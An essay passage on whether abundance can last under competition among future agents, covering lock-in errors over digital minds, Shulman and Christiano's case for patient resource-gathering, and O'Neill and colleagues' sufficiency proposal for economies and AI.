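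Well-meaning rulers could lock in an error too. The philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that the best futures are fragile, so a society that looks like a utopia could still contain a moral catastrophe that its members don't notice. Population rules are an obvious place for such an error. If the authority wrongly decided that digital minds feel nothing, it might permanently deny trillions of suffering beings a claim to resources. If it wrongly decided that they do have feelings, humans might give up most of their resources to machines that feel nothing.

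One way to reduce the danger would be to make only the limit on numbers permanent and leave other laws open to change. Without a procedure for correcting the limit, any mistake in it could never be fixed, but whoever could use that procedure might also use it to abolish the limit.

Assadi doesn't recommend a world government, and he suggests that improving coordination among separate powers may be more promising. He also admits that trying to prevent an evolutionary future may be pointless. If competition has shaped history much more than people's decisions have, one more decision may not achieve much.

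### Waiting to enjoy the surplus

Competition might be less dangerous if people with good values could compete as hard as anyone else. Shulman made this argument in 2012, and Paul Christiano, later known for his work on AI alignment, developed it the next year. An agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources now and pursue its real aims later, once it is safe from rivals. Until then, it would behave much like an agent that only wanted to expand.

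For example, two groups of settlers start with equal territory. One wants only more territory and grows 10 percent a year. The other wants happy citizens. If it spends enough on them to slow its growth to 9 percent a year, it will have 29 percent of the combined territory after a century. If it saves everything instead, it will still have half, which it can then spend on its citizens' happiness. Patience would also protect against the owners with unlimited wants, because they would no longer save more than everyone else.

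The drawback is that nobody enjoys the surplus in the meantime. The patient settlers live as frugally as their rivals, perhaps for thousands of years, and must trust that a safe period will come, which might never happen if weapons keep favoring attackers. Competition may also change the settlers. Assadi points out that agents could lose goals they don't use, much as whales lost their feet, so after a long race the descendants might no longer want what their ancestors were saving for. Minds that never cared about anything except expansion might also need fewer resources to run. Patience is plausible for agents with exact memories and strong self-control, though human families have rarely managed it for more than a few generations.

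### Aiming for enough

People could also make abundance last by limiting their wants. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose that economies and AI systems should both aim for sufficiency, which means meeting several needs at once without pushing any of them to an extreme. They work in post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries, and they borrow the image of a doughnut from the economist Kate Raworth. The inner edge is the least that people need, the outer edge is the most that the planet can bear, and the aim is to stay between the two.

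The proposal includes caps on resource use, such as limits on data centers' energy use. With a cap, the rebound effect could not push resource use past a fixed point, however cheap production became. O'Neill and colleagues also want communities to decide through democratic debate how much is enough. They argue that unlimited pleasure can destroy the ability to enjoy anything, so restraint could leave people better off even when resources are plentiful.

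In the abundance formula, halving everyone's wants does as much as doubling output, so sufficiency addresses the part of the problem that growth alone can't solve. Parts of the case for sufficiency are weaker. O'Neill and colleagues hold that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, but Stevenson and Wolfers found no leveling off. People may also disagree about what is enough, and what the majority considers enough might feel like poverty to the rest. A cap on resources would not stop population growth, so more people would have to share the same total.

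Rivalry is the greatest obstacle to permanent abundance. O'Neill and colleagues want to ease competition between AI companies by putting them under democratic or nonprofit ownership, and to govern AI as a global commons through many overlapping authorities, as Ostrom described. Without such governance, a country that stopped growing while an equally large rival grew 30 percent a year would have about a fourteenth of the rival's output after ten years. Its people might be content, but they would need a treaty, a protector or very good defenses to stay that way.
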